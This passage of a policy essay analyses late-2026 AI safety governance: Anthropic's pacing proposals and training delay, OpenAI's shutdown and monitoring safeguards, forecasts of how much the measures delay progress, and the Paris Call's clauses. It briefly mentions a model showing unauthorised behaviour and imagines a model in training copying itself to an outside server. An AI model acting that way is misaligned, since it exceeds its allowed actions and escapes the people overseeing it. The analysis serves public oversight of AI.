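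In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This differs from the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which compares the overall pace with past trends rather than with what the pace would have been without AI. The finding is useful to regulators, but it also makes a company that sells AI to researchers look good, so its publication is little evidence of whether METR could publish something that seriously hurt the company.

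On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A delayed launch is among the better signs that a principle has had an effect, but OpenAI was applying a release standard and might have done so whatever word its chief executive had endorsed two weeks earlier. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

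OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the most measurable detail, that OpenAI can stop the output of its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. It also reports that OpenAI's monitoring stops work automatically if a model in training reaches the internet.

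Pachocki then proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is about 4, and better models score lower. This number would be a big improvement on "pace". But it depends on the text used for testing, so companies would have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. It also measures general ability, not whether a model is dangerous.

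A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each of a series of thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing, starting with how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass the check.

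### Six weeks and 14 days

OpenAI published that proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law built on five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models, and the government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
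- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** for 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the government can stop companies from training or releasing models past certain levels of capability if safety and security have not improved to match.

The last of these is close to responsible scaling, with a government in charge. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposed letting a federal law override stricter state laws in most areas or shield companies that comply with it from liability for harm. This answers part of Karpf's objection, since a company seeking comfortable rules would probably have asked for both provisions.

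Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It had delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were still inadequate in January. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

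For future models, it adopted a waiting period of 14 days "as an experiment". This is the nearest that pacing has come to an operational commitment:

- **Who acts:** Anthropic.
- **Trigger:** it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic presumably decides which models do.
- **Action:** it does not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on safety can go ahead.
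- **Deadline:** the first 14 days after training.
- **Who checks:** Amodei's announcement does not assign anyone, but METR's staff inside the company are well placed to notice a breach.

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the lower figure that Amodei recommended for everyone. The Straits Times attributed the gap to competition and to investors, who had been able to buy Anthropic's shares only since November. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström returned to his car analogy and said that he should have written 85 km/h, not 50. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days.

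### How six weeks becomes three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to work out what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave its estimates the next day:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
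| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The Project uses a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate how much a given policy would delay these milestones. The figures are medians of wide distributions, so they are very uncertain. Lifland also generously assumed that the longest wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

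Anthropic postponed only one training run and did not stop its other research, which helps explain why the first estimate seems so small. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, and the January run can use whatever they find. A simplified calculation, which is not the Project's own, shows how a six-week delay can set research back by much less than six weeks. Suppose the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster. Getting it 42 days late would then lose 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. If the model would have made research 20 per cent faster, the loss would be about eight days.

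A wait after every model causes more delay because it applies to each round of self-improvement. That is probably why the estimated delay is longer for the later milestone.

Lifland makes clear that the estimates cover only when capabilities arrive. They leave out what Anthropic did with the six weeks, although the whole purpose of the delay was to allow time for safety work. If even a few of the 18,000 flaws would have let somebody steal a model, fixing them could matter more than a month's delay, but the total doesn't show how serious the flaws were. The estimates also leave out any effect of Anthropic's example on its rivals. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low, and that the 14-day wait is also useful as practice.

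Even with these allowances, the measures add up to weeks, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far more than the American lead over China could provide. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei's idea is to block models whose safety has not kept up, but Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, so a cap would depend less on contested judgements.

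### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November, between the two essays, governments and companies met in Paris and signed what the French presidency published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version calls it a declaration. It builds on earlier texts, including the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, and its main promises are as follows:

| Subject | Who acts | What they promise | What is missing |
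|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | All signatories | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | A date, and anyone to decide what is sensitive |
| Safety standards | All signatories | "Strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | The standards, where a country has none |
| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | A date and a checker |
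| Outside evaluation | Developers | To support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Anyone to decide what is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers | To build mechanisms that can stop models they control | A date, a checker, and a rule for using them |
| Incidents | All signatories | To set up information sharing and early warning | A duty to report any particular incident |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer confidential channels without fear of retaliation | A date |

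The clause on safety standards is the strongest because it provides for independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. Its effect could range from large to none, depending on whether a country has detailed rules for frontier AI. The promise to whistleblowers is the easiest to check, since an employee can find out whether a government has opened a reporting channel.

The shutdown clause is ambitious in that it covers training and internal use as well as released products. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But developers promise only to have the mechanism. If a signatory's engineers see a model in training copying itself to an outside server, they should have a way to stop it, but the Paris Call does not require them to use it or set a time limit. OpenAI's 35 seconds is far more precise than anything the governments obtained. The clause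 also applies only to operations within a developer's control, which excludes copies of a model whose weights anybody can download.

The commitment on outside evaluation is the most heavily qualified. Developers will support it where appropriate and proportionate, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits no outside evaluators could argue that it has complied. On other subjects, the signatories promise nothing. Developers "acknowledge" the risk from people who remove the safeguards from downloadable models, and the signatories see value in exploring whether a shared system for handling incidents would help.

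The largest omission is a shared limit on risk. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but it doesn't set a common threshold or repeat the promise to hold back a model whose severe risks a company can't manage. It doesn't contain the September principle either. The word "pace" appears once, in a passage about evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", where it applies to the speed of testing, not of development.

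### Who signed in Paris

Early reports of who had signed differ from the list that the Dutch government published a day later. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories were:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

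The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Of the four companies whose leaders had endorsed pacing in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed. France and Britain did sign, although both had stayed out of the Call for Control and Britain had refused to sign the previous Paris declaration in February 2025.

In September, CeSIA, the French group behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments for a common threshold on recursive self-improvement that outsiders would verify. The Paris Call sets no threshold for that or any other danger, so it fails CeSIA's main test. It does promise an off switch, but that is a poor substitute for agreement on when to use it.

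The signatories argue that no state or company can manage these risks alone, and that common methods of evaluation have to come first. They have a point, since two governments can't agree on a limit for hacking ability if one measures it with simulated networks and the other with written questions. A standard format for test results would make comparison easier. It would also help a country like Sierra Leone, which probably can't afford to test frontier models itself. But the signatories set no date for publishing the first results, and the text lets each of them withhold whatever it considers sensitive.
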